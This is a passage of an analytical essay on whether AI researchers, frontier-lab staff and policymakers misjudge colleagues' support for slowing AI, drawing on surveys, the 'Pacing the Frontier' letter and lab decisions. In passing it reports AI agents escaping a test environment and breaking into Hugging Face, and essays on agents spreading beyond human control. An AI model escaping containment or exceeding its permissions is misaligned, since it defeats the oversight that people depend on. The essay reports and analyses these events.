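Even these gaps do not clearly amount to pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense, because the average guesses were still that scaling sceptics and critics of benchmarks were in the majority. The statement about dubious research comes closer, since two thirds agreed with it and the average guess was 48%. But the middle band ran from 40% to 60%, so someone who chose it might have meant a minority or a majority. We therefore cannot tell how many respondents thought they were outnumbered.

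People's tendency to guess too close to 50% could account for some of the gaps. If respondents had known the true figures but reported a number halfway between the truth and 50%, their average guess about benchmarks would have been 69%, close to the 65% they actually gave. The same rule would have given 34% for scaling, where the average guess was 47%, and 66% for drawing on other disciplines, where it was 53%. It could not have pushed the guess about dubious research below half. This tendency may therefore explain most of the benchmark gap, but the other three gaps are harder to explain this way.

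A bigger worry is that the sample may not represent the field. Respondents guessed about all 6,323 researchers, but Michael and colleagues could compare the guesses only with the answers of the 327 who replied. More than a third of these had heard of the survey through Twitter. If the average guess about scaling was right for the whole field, sceptics must have been more than four times as likely to reply as believers. A difference that large seems unlikely, though a smaller one could have widened the gap between the guesses and the answers.

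Respondents may also have misjudged the field's views because they pictured more industry researchers than the survey sample contained. Of those who replied, 73% worked in universities and 22% in industry, and the two groups disagreed on some questions. Michael and colleagues found that 82% of the academics thought private firms had too much influence over the field, compared with 58% of those in industry. On average, respondents guessed that 61% would hold this view, which would be about right for a field made up mainly of company researchers. This can't fully explain the wrong guesses, because 68% of industry respondents wanted to draw more on other disciplines, while the average guess was 53%.

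### Where the guesses were right

The researchers guessed much more accurately on the questions closest to the AI race. Their average guess was 2 points too low on whether AGI should be a priority and 1 point too high on whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe. These results count against premise 2. In 2022, a minority of the researchers in this sample took catastrophe seriously, and the field had a good idea of its size. Most of that minority were in the position of Dev, the hypothetical employee who correctly thinks his colleagues are calm.

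The result for catastrophe is stronger evidence than the result for AGI. People who chose at random among the five bands would have averaged 50%, only 8 points from the true figure for AGI, so a fairly accurate guess there need not reflect much knowledge. Random guesses about catastrophe would have missed by 14 points. Michael and colleagues concluded that everyone already knew the importance of AGI was controversial, and that publishing the result would let researchers know that they knew it.

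The results on regulation are harder to classify. Michael and colleagues called the guesses accurate on average, but the average was 6 points below the true figure of 41% in favour. That would count as a misperception under the 5-point threshold that Geiger and colleagues used for climate attitudes, but not under the older 10-point one. The low average came from the 31% of respondents who guessed that no more than 20% of the field favoured regulation. The rest must have averaged about 46%, slightly too high. A supporter of regulation in the first group would have felt far more isolated than she was, but she would have been right that most of her colleagues disagreed with her. An accurate survey would have shown her that supporters were more numerous than she expected but still a minority.

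Confident respondents did not guess more accurately. The 5% who were completely confident had the largest average error, about 21 points, while those who were only slightly confident had the smallest, about 18.5. The gap is small, but it gives no reason to put more trust in researchers who are certain of what the field thinks.

The wording of the statements limits what these answers can show about support for a slowdown. The statement that AGI should be a priority mentioned benefits as well as risks, so someone could agree because she was looking forward to AGI. "Plausible" might mean likely or merely possible, and 23% of respondents thought both that a catastrophe was plausible and that NLP's future effect on the world would be good. Some respondents objected that all-out nuclear war was too high a threshold and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. No statement addressed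 whether AI development should go more slowly. The closest was that the field focused too much on scale. Agreement was 72%, 14 points higher than respondents had predicted, but people can hold that view because they find large models scientifically dull.

### How worried researchers have been since

Later surveys included more questions about danger, but their main results don't cover what researchers think their colleagues believe. The best known is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, from the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023, Katja Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper two years later, so the answers are older than the publication date suggests.

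Grace and colleagues asked every participant to suppose that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome. The median probability for "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example, was 5%, and 38% of participants gave at least 10%. Different random groups then answered one of three more direct questions about extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Depending on the question, 41% to 51% put the chance above 10%. The share was 51% for extinction caused by humans' inability to control AI and 47% for extinction caused by AI in any way. The second event includes the first and so cannot be less probable, which means the difference is due either to chance or to the wording.

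One question nearly measures support for a coordinated slowdown. Participants chose the rate of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This assumption removes the fear of being overtaken. Slower progress was preferred by 35%, including 5% who wanted it much slower, while 27% chose the current speed and 39% wanted faster progress. However, about 70% of those asked wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

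In 2023, premise 1 was true of this group's worry about AI but not of its support for slowing down. Many researchers thought the danger was real, but most did not want a slower pace, even if everyone slowed down together. A researcher who wanted to slow down and guessed that most of her peers did not would have been right about them. Opinion may well have shifted since, and public statements by lab leaders in 2026 suggest it has in some places, but a 2023 survey can't show by how much.

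Grace and colleagues also asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% of those asked answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The question was about why other people worry, probably the general public, and not about how many researchers do. The result suggests that a worried researcher might keep quiet partly because her colleagues could take her worry for ignorance.

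### The dispute over framing and selection

Several researchers thought the AI Impacts questions were slanted. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questionnaire and declined to answer it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly objected to having to assume that machines will exceed humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the questions named no mechanism by which AI would kill everyone. Critics also pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations that have campaigned on existential risks from AI.

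Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers take extinction seriously, and that at least one survey should include the question. The objection about framing still has some force, because the form of the question heavily affected answers in the group's own data. Grace and colleagues asked participants when machines would surpass humans at every task. Participants who named a year for a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. If rewording a question about dates can double the answer, the exact percentages for extinction deserve little trust.

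The complaint about selection is weaker. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who also ignored her invitation, suspected that junior people were more likely to reply because they get less email. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes. They also paid participants and revealed little about the topic in the invitation, and only about a tenth of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. The response rate was 15%, so their checks could have missed some bias.

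Grace, whose small office surveys people about their views on AI, also told Scientific American that she did not know what all her own colleagues believed about extinction. She thought their views were "more all over the place than people think".

A team at University College London tried to avoid the framing problem by giving respondents no scenario. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) came out in March, but its data too were collected much earlier, in June and July 2024. The team emailed nearly 100,000 people who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% of the answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues saw this as a corrective to the attention that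 extinction gets in the media and in policy.

The two surveys' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction and is certain that AI will spread misinformation may well name misinformation in answer to an open question. Misinformation also ranked first when Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme". The 3% figure also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2%) and unspecified fears about safety (1.6%), and they put a reply that AGI was approaching and "we are not ready" in the last of these. An open question shows what comes to mind first, but a researcher may support a slowdown because of her second or third worry.

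The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues makes it harder to believe that a large, silent majority of researchers wants to slow down, since only 9% of respondents thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable. Those who agreed were more likely than others to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, and also more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Fatalism might lead people who think AGI is inevitable to favor speed, but enthusiasm for the technology could equally explain both answers. Respondents could also believe that AGI will arrive some day without believing that nobody can slow the race to it.

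A much smaller survey shows how much wording can change the result within a single questionnaire. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he had emailed. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since the figures total 120%, at least 20% agreed with both statements if the same people answered both questions. One can consistently think a danger is exaggerated and still want researchers to attend to it. But a campaigner or sceptic could quote only the figure that suits them, and a colleague who heard only that figure would have a poor idea of what the group thought.

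Field recruited most of the safety researchers in his survey from a fellowship programme on AI safety, and warned that people already interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. He also asked when humanity should build AGI. Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided.

### From universities to the labs

None of these four surveys was designed to sample the staff of frontier labs. Each includes some people from industry, but they might work for a bank or a translation start-up. About 70 people in the NLP sample (22%) worked in industry, as did fewer than 20 of Field's respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, the largest of the four, drew 77% of its respondents from universities and research organisations. None of the surveys measured whether people in the labs misjudge one another.

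The surveys suggest that even people who work with data all day can misjudge what their colleagues think. The NLP researchers were off by 20 or 30 percentage points on matters they argued about constantly, so lab staff could presumably make the same mistake. The surveys also give a rough idea of opinion in the profession from which labs recruit.

Going further than that is risky, because people choose where to work. Someone who fears AI may refuse to join a frontier lab, or may join one in the hope of making it safer. The little evidence available suggests that industry researchers worry less. O'Donovan and colleagues found company researchers more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Field asked respondents how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, that catastrophic risks are overstated. Industry respondents averaged 3.6, academics 3.3 and safety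 researchers 1.6. A frontier lab employs both engineers and safety researchers, so its average would depend on its mix of the two and might be a poor guide to any one team.

Researchers' guesses about their colleagues' views generalize from academia to AI labs even less well than their own opinions do. A professor forms her impression of the field from papers, conferences and social media, which overrepresent outspoken people, while an engineer at a lab forms hers from meetings and lunches with coworkers. The engineer may know her coworkers' views better than the professor knows the field's, or her coworkers may be more guarded with her. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* made their own views known, but their signatures do not show what people who did not sign think, or what anyone guesses those people think.

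Researchers' opinions are likely to become harder to survey. O'Donovan and colleagues warned that as companies take over more AI research, their interest in secrecy could put those opinions out of reach. The missing figure would be easy to collect from researchers who still answer surveys. Grace and colleagues already ask about a change of pace that affects every project equally, so they would only need to add a question asking each participant to estimate what share of the others chose "slower".

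## What lab employees have said in public, and what it revealed

There is no good survey of frontier lab staff, so the best evidence about their views is what they have said in public. Until 2026, most of them said little about whether AI development should slow down. In July 2026, more than a thousand signed a statement about the pace of AI. The number surprised people who had watched the labs for years, but it is harder to find out whether it also surprised the staff.

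### Why staff kept quiet

Around 2022, as OpenAI and DeepMind began to sell products, they tightened control over what staff could publish and post online, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. A former employee described OpenAI's review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most of the feedback from outside the research team concerned how a text would come across, and the former employee said the process influenced which projects people would take on.

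In *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025), Bagiński and Buteau addressed lab employees who had joined to make AI safer, thought the race was unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or disempowerment, and would prefer a ban on AGI. They urged these employees to state these views publicly and to explain that a saner world would agree not to build dangerous superhuman AI until it knew how to do so safely.

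Several lab employees replied beneath the post. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind said that large companies let staff appear on podcasts or talk to journalists only if they trust them not to cause embarrassing headlines, and that communications departments often demand the right to edit a podcast. An employee who used an interview to call for a halt would probably not get permission again. The researcher did not expect anyone to lose their job over a single remark, but was more worried that if safety staff caused public trouble, senior managers might see them as radicals and stop listening to them on internal decisions. The researcher also doubted that speaking out would achieve much, since eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton were already warning the public and a ban looked politically hopeless.

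These are the motives of the hypothetical Ben and Carla, and neither depends on misjudging colleagues. But the researcher did make a guess about colleagues, saying it would be a shock if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, publicly asked the world to shut down every AI company, including their own.

Other employees disagreed with the proposal itself. One at OpenAI opposed a pause but defended colleagues' freedom to call for one. Another thought there was only a tiny chance that superintelligence would kill or disempower humanity in the next few decades. This person felt good about speeding the technology up and would support a ban only on dangerous kinds of superintelligence. Before these two spoke, it would have been a mistake to assume that either secretly wanted a pause.

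The reply that best fits the four-premise argument came from an employee who worked on making Anthropic's models more capable. This person called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless and thought a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement. They wrote that they would probably resign if they thought large fractions of people at other labs felt the same way, but they did not think any meaningful group elsewhere was reasoning as they were. So this employee stayed partly because of a belief about people at other companies. The belief may have been accurate. If it was too pessimistic, a survey could have shown what people at other labs felt, but not whether those people would resign too.

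The same employee regularly voiced these opinions inside Anthropic with few social consequences, but expected worse ones at other labs. If that was typical, people would most badly misjudge the views of those at other companies, whom they rarely hear talk freely.

A former OpenAI researcher recalled "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly. They felt it even during a period when they hardly cared whether they kept the job, and afterwards they often couldn't identify anything concrete that had been worth fearing. In their view, very few people in that setting act on their own beliefs, because almost everyone is watching what everyone else is watching. This is one person's recollection, but it comes close to describing pluralistic ignorance from the inside.

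People who replied publicly to a post about silence are not a representative sample of those who stay silent. Still, the replies show that silence had several causes within the same few companies, and that misjudging colleagues was at most one of them. One critic of the DeepMind researcher's position thought the combined effect was a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which political leaders looked to the labs for a sign of danger, saw none, and did not respond.

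### The chief executives' conditional offers

Chief executives can speak more freely. In January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shared a stage at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. According to the forum's transcript, Amodei worried about what would happen "if we're all racing and we go so fast that there's no guardrails". Hassabis said it might be good to move slightly slower than he was predicting, so that society could get the transition right. "I would prefer that," Amodei agreed. "I think that would be better for the world." Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reported the exchange.

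In another session, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate pausing the development of bigger models, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause too. "I think so," he replied. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces a fuller version of his answer, quoted by the writer Robert Wright, in which Hassabis added that he had always dreamed of the labs collaborating scientifically as AGI came near.

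Chang's question is close to a textbook test for telling an assurance game from a prisoner's dilemma, because it asks what the company would do if every rival held back. Hassabis said he would not keep going while the others paused. In a prisoner's dilemma he would have kept going, although Transformer wrote that he and Amodei were trapped in one. The two executives described an assurance game in which neither could count on the others. Hassabis said that a pause would need international collaboration, and Amodei said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

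An executive who planned to exploit everyone else's pause could have given the same answers, because they committed him to nothing. But if each man believed the other, neither can have thought after Davos that he was alone in preferring a slower pace. They had heard each other say it in front of an audience, which made it close to common knowledge between them. Both companies still went on building, which favours the rival explanation that competition, not ignorance, drives the race, at least for these two men. It is weaker evidence about the heads of OpenAI, Meta or the Chinese labs, who were not part of the exchange.

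On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing, Axios reported. The call came in a paper by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. They argued that AI was approaching recursive self-improvement, the point where AI systems build better AI systems and humans lose meaningful oversight of the process. As evidence, the company disclosed that by May its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Amodei then argued in an essay for binding regulation and said transparency alone was no longer enough, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*.

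In July, Hassabis proposed a body led by the United States that would test every frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not the public could download it. He told Axios that companies would see being tested as prestigious, because it would mean their models mattered (*Exclusive: Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). If he is right, some labs would join even if they cared little about the danger.

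### Twelve hundred signatures

On 28 July 2026, employees of several competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this was not guaranteed. They said the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. *Pacing the Frontier* argued that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competitive pressure discouraged companies and countries from slowing down alone, and the world lacked the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" for pacing automated AI development.

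They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so a government could grant their whole request without any lab delaying the training of its next model.

A copy of the list from the first day has 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 gave only their employer. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post in Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, reports 1,224 signatures by the next day. The figure of 1,171, which also appeared on the statement's website, seems to date from the hours in between. The table combines the first-day list with figures that Andrew Trask compiled that evening, which Mowshowitz quotes. Trask used LinkedIn to estimate the number of staff.

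| Company | Signatures on the first-day list | Trask's count that evening | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | not given | not given | not given |

The other 18 signatories on the first-day list worked for smaller labs such as Thinking Machines or for other large companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. The shares are rough. Trask's total of 10,219 employees must be mainly for DeepMind, because Google as a whole has far more, but *Pacing the Frontier* also has signatories from elsewhere in Google, including its cloud business. DeepMind's true share is therefore probably below 1.9%.

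The most senior names included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Mowshowitz found the absence of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, conspicuous. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, used game theory terms to explain why he signed. He wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

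The wording attracted signatories who disagreed about whether AI development should slow down. Mowshowitz credited three choices: the organisers separated preparing to intervene from intervening now, they wrote of "pacing" and avoided "pause" and "slowdown", and they left the full extent of the danger unstated. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, didn't know whether slower progress would ever be necessary, but signed because he thought it negligent to have no plan. Another OpenAI employee signed but opposed any halt and promised to fight a permanent pause. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many signatories and told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't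 want a pause".

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, thought the statement understated the danger. He thought its opening remark, that a better future was not guaranteed, was a mild way to describe experts disagreeing over whether the chance of destroying civilisation was 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks", because readers would think of models that break out of test environments, while many signatories would mean machines that replace humanity. He would have preferred a sentence about needing the option to stop before automated research ran out of control.

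Mowshowitz also preferred that sentence, but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. Both judgments can be right, and the compromise limits what Schulman's common knowledge can do. An Anthropic researcher who saw OpenAI's chief scientist on the list learned that he wanted tools for pacing, but not how dangerous he thought the situation was or at what point he would be willing to use the tools. She would need that missing information in an assurance game between their companies.

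### Who learned something from it?

Outsiders changed their estimates after the statement. Mowshowitz called it strong evidence that support for avoiding disaster was "stronger than we thought". Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI employee, revised the probabilities he gave to several possible futures and became substantially more optimistic that people would choose wisely. He did so largely because of the statement, but also because of other evidence from the previous two months. Neither man worked at a lab at the time, so their revisions don't show pluralistic ignorance among lab employees, which would mean that the employees had misjudged one another's views.

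Nobody appears to have asked staff before 28 July how many of their colleagues would sign, and without those estimates there is no way to establish whether they had misjudged one another. The only evidence is a few remarks. The OpenAI employee who opposed any halt wrote that this was the first thing to give them hope that coordination was possible. This change in expectation matters for premise 4, that revealing agreement makes coordination possible. But the employee may have known all along what colleagues thought and been surprised only that they managed to agree on a text. A signatory at Google DeepMind was glad that "this is consensus across labs", which if anything overestimates what 4% of staff can show.

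The 2025 guess that no more than 50 employees would speak out referred to people who would ask for everyone to be shut down. Most of the 1,224 signatories did not sign a call for that. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". The guess was right if only a few dozen signatories would have gone as far as a shutdown, though it may look like a large error in hindsight.

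A statement like this can also mislead the people it is supposed to inform. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI guessed that 20% of her colleagues were worried about the pace, when 60% were and most of them had never opened the page. Seeing 3% sign would give her no reason to raise her guess, and she might lower it. Signatures set a minimum for how many people agree, so they can only correct someone whose estimate was below that minimum.

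### Other ways to explain the signatures

The statement is evidence of hidden agreement only if many of the signatories had been worried for some time and had kept their worry from colleagues. There are several reasons to doubt this.

Some employees may have signed because their employers approved. An Anthropic employee who added her name beneath that of her chief executive was not revealing a forbidden opinion, and may have been pleasing her boss. The share of staff who signed was highest at Anthropic, the company whose chief executive signed, which fits this explanation. But the share would also be highest there if worried people preferred to work at Anthropic in the first place, and more than 90% of its staff felt able not to sign. Meta offers a better test. On the day its chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the talk at rival labs was "overwhelmingly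 filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The Meta employees who signed had no such encouragement from their chief executive, and only 62 did so on the first day, at a company with tens of thousands of employees.

Almost a quarter of the first signatories signed anonymously, even though the statement was mild and two of the largest employers had endorsed it. They must have expected some backlash from signing openly, though it could have come from strangers online or a future employer as easily as from colleagues.

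A second doubt is that the employees' worry may have been new rather than previously hidden. On 21 July, a week before the statement appeared, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said the incident had started a broader shift in how the labs thought about safety. Amodei's account of his own views fits this explanation. In September, he wrote that slowing down had made little sense when it was first proposed in 2023, because the models were then too weak for anyone to learn much from the extra time. He said he had changed his mind because progress had become drastically faster since about the summer and the break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do.

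However, the lab employees who called the race reckless in 2025 were worried before the break-in, and both Davos and Anthropic's June proposal also came before it. The incident could also have worked as the kind of fire alarm that Yudkowsky thought would never come, an event that makes an existing worry respectable. Only an anonymous survey from the spring of 2026 could have shown outsiders whether a thousand people had just become frightened or had just felt free to admit it.

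The low shares are a further problem, because pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense requires a majority. Support could be much higher than the share who signed, since nobody has published how many people the organisers approached. If they reached only a fifth of Anthropic's staff, about half of those they reached signed. Mowshowitz thought that the organisers had concentrated on senior people and that far more than 4% of the best-known people had signed. Senior staff may also be unusually worried. Marks, a researcher quoted by Fortune (2026), said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If so, the list is better evidence of what senior staff think than of what the average engineer thinks.

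Some critics doubted that the signatories were worried. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive. The signatories had already argued in the letter that competition punishes whoever slows down alone, but making that argument required no sacrifice from them. Others suspected the large labs of wanting rules that would keep smaller competitors out, which The Next Web called an accusation, not a proven motive. A reader of Mowshowitz's post pointed out that employees' letters tend to work when they put pressure on their own management, whereas this one made its request to the government.

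Self-interest is a poor explanation for the signatories who later made personal sacrifices. Jacob Coxon signed in July while working at Anthropic and resigned in September. Fortune (2026) reported that he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His resignation is stronger evidence of sincerity than signatures alone, but it is a single case.

Even with these doubts, the statement supports premise 1 fairly well, but it provides almost no evidence for premise 2. Several hundred people at rival companies, many of them powerful, were worried enough to say so. The statement does not establish that they were a majority, or that they had thought they were a minority.

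### What the labs did next

If hidden disagreement had kept the labs racing, their behaviour should have changed once so many people had spoken. Some of it did, but the labs responded differently. In August, OpenAI delayed its Astra model after finding that it might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety. In the same month, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this reversed the companies' usual public positions, as Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two.

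The delay was short. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. Anthropic released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models that addressed customers' complaints about cost and refusals. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and needed to persuade investors that they were growing fast, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This gave them an incentive to keep racing that a survey of colleagues would not remove.

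The argument then became more open, particularly at OpenAI. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that an all-out race "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". Ball published an essay about AI agents that could earn money, buy computing power and spread beyond human control. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger supported the departing Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Axios reported that he also said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Colleagues can hardly go on believing that their leaders are calm when a head of research writes this under his own name.

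Yet staff said they carried on because of competition. Marks said that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" rivals. Like Carla, he knew that his colleagues were worried, and even thought he knew which of them worried most, but he still expected the race to continue.

Some opinions still were not voiced openly. By November, according to Mills, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that anyone could safely release the companies' strongest unreleased models. Some proposed keeping the best models for internal use, others wanted to stop training new ones, and several feared that executives would put profit before safety. These views are much stronger than those in the July statement, and Mills's sources shared them anonymously. They may have been protecting their careers or respecting confidentiality agreements about unreleased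 products.

Pluralistic ignorance remains most plausible here. An employee who wants training to stop can now find a thousand colleagues' names under a request for tools, but no such list for her own opinion. If others who share it will talk to a reporter only anonymously, she could easily think she is more isolated than she is. She could also misjudge her superiors. Marks's remark about senior staff seems to conflict with the complaint that executives had lost touch, unless the worried senior staff are mostly researchers rather than the people who set release dates. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even when doing so was costly.

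A week later, on 30 November, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei had disclosed the six-week training delay. Anthropic wanted the time to strengthen the security around its models and improve their alignment. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's post, Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. A commenter on that post noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work.

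In July, the signatories had written that competitive pressure discouraged any company from slowing down alone, but four months later one of their companies did. Either the pressure was weaker than they had claimed, or six weeks was short enough that the company could slow down despite it. Lifland called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but not a large enough one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted without argument that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

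The delay is hard to attribute to the July statement. Amodei borrowed the statement's language, and staff who had signed it may have made a delay easier to propose inside the company. But his stated reason was a higher standard for Anthropic's own models, not any assurance about rivals, and by then he also had the break-in and several months of faster progress to consider. He did not make the delay conditional on anyone else's, whereas Premise 4 predicts that labs will slow down because they now expect one another to.

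A smaller step by Anthropic has more to do with those expectations. In September, Amodei committed to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees', and he wrote that this had begun by November. The evaluators are supposed to check that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. If rivals could trust those reports, they would no longer have to guess whether Anthropic was holding back. Anthropic took this step without waiting for the others, but it can reassure them only about Anthropic. For it to support a coordinated slowdown, OpenAI, Google and the rest would have to admit evaluators too. By early December 2026, the main developers had not agreed on a common pace.

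## What policymakers think, and what they think others think

In *Pacing the Frontier*, the lab employees asked Washington to help develop tools for slowing AI. A legislator who wants to respond has to guess how many colleagues would vote for a slower pace and whether voters would support it. A government has to guess whether its rivals would slow down too. Officials could be too pessimistic about any of these groups, and evidence that they misjudge one is not evidence that they misjudge the others.

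### What officials say about themselves

The most detailed survey covers local officials, who are far removed from the AI race. For *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after ChatGPT came out. The share who thought AI should be regulated rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 75% to 84% among Democrats, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. In 2022, the officials were about evenly split over whether AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be positive or negative. By 2023, 55% expected it to be negative and 22% positive.

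Such a fast change can produce misperceptions. Suppose a Republican county commissioner in 2023 assumed that her party's local officials still held the views they had held a year earlier. She would have thought that only a minority of them supported regulation, when about two thirds did. But the main findings cover only officials' own views, so they do not show whether many made this mistake.

The results also provide little evidence of officials' views on a slowdown. The officials favoured stricter data privacy rules (80%) and regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair (72%), but a government could introduce both without delaying any training runs. More than half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

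Surveys of congressional staff reach people closer to national policy but are less thorough. HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* describes a poll by CNCT's Capitol Pulse in which 86% of aides named government, not private industry, as the first place to look for regulation. HillFaith gives no sample size, and the 86% is the unweighted average of 77% for Republican offices and 96% for Democratic ones. By age, the figures are 88% for aides over 30 and 94% for younger ones. If all these figures come from the same respondents, the true overall share was at least 88%, and at least 58% of respondents must have worked in Democratic offices. Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports another Capitol Pulse result, in which 57% of aides wanted a combination of federal and state rules.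 Neither question was about the pace of AI development.

Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked people on Capitol Hill to predict what Congress would do. In April 2026, 11% thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass in the current Congress. In an earlier edition, 13% expected AI regulation to pass that year. People can expect a bill to fail because of a crowded calendar, a threatened veto or a dispute over details, so comparing the 11% with the 86% doesn't show that aides underestimate one another. Only 43% expected Congress to pass protections for children online, a cause that few members would say they oppose. Some versions of a federal AI framework would also mainly override state laws, so a person who wants AI to slow down might be glad to see one fail.

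Members of Congress have voiced similar doubts about their own institution. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House subcommittee's discussion with AI executives and academics in April 2026. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, said that AI was "not going anywhere", then asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, feared disaster if lawmakers did not act early, but said "I don't have faith in this institution" to set up sensible guardrails.

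After that meeting, Crane and Frost each knew that a member of the other party was afraid. They also heard from colleagues with different concerns. John McGuire of Virginia worried that an AI system might stop American forces from using lethal force because it judged the action immoral. Eric Burlison of Missouri praised the industry and asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies. A survey that counted worried members would include McGuire, even though his worry is a reason to make AI more obedient, not to build it more slowly.

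### The official who was more worried than the advocates

Nate Soares has argued for years that advocates are too timid with politicians. In 2025, he described a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He urged the other guests to say what they really thought, but the boldest suggestion any of them made was that future AI systems might help Iran obtain nuclear material. The official replied with a much greater fear, that AI would begin to improve itself and a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. The official thought this could start within three years. The other guests later told Soares they had been surprised.

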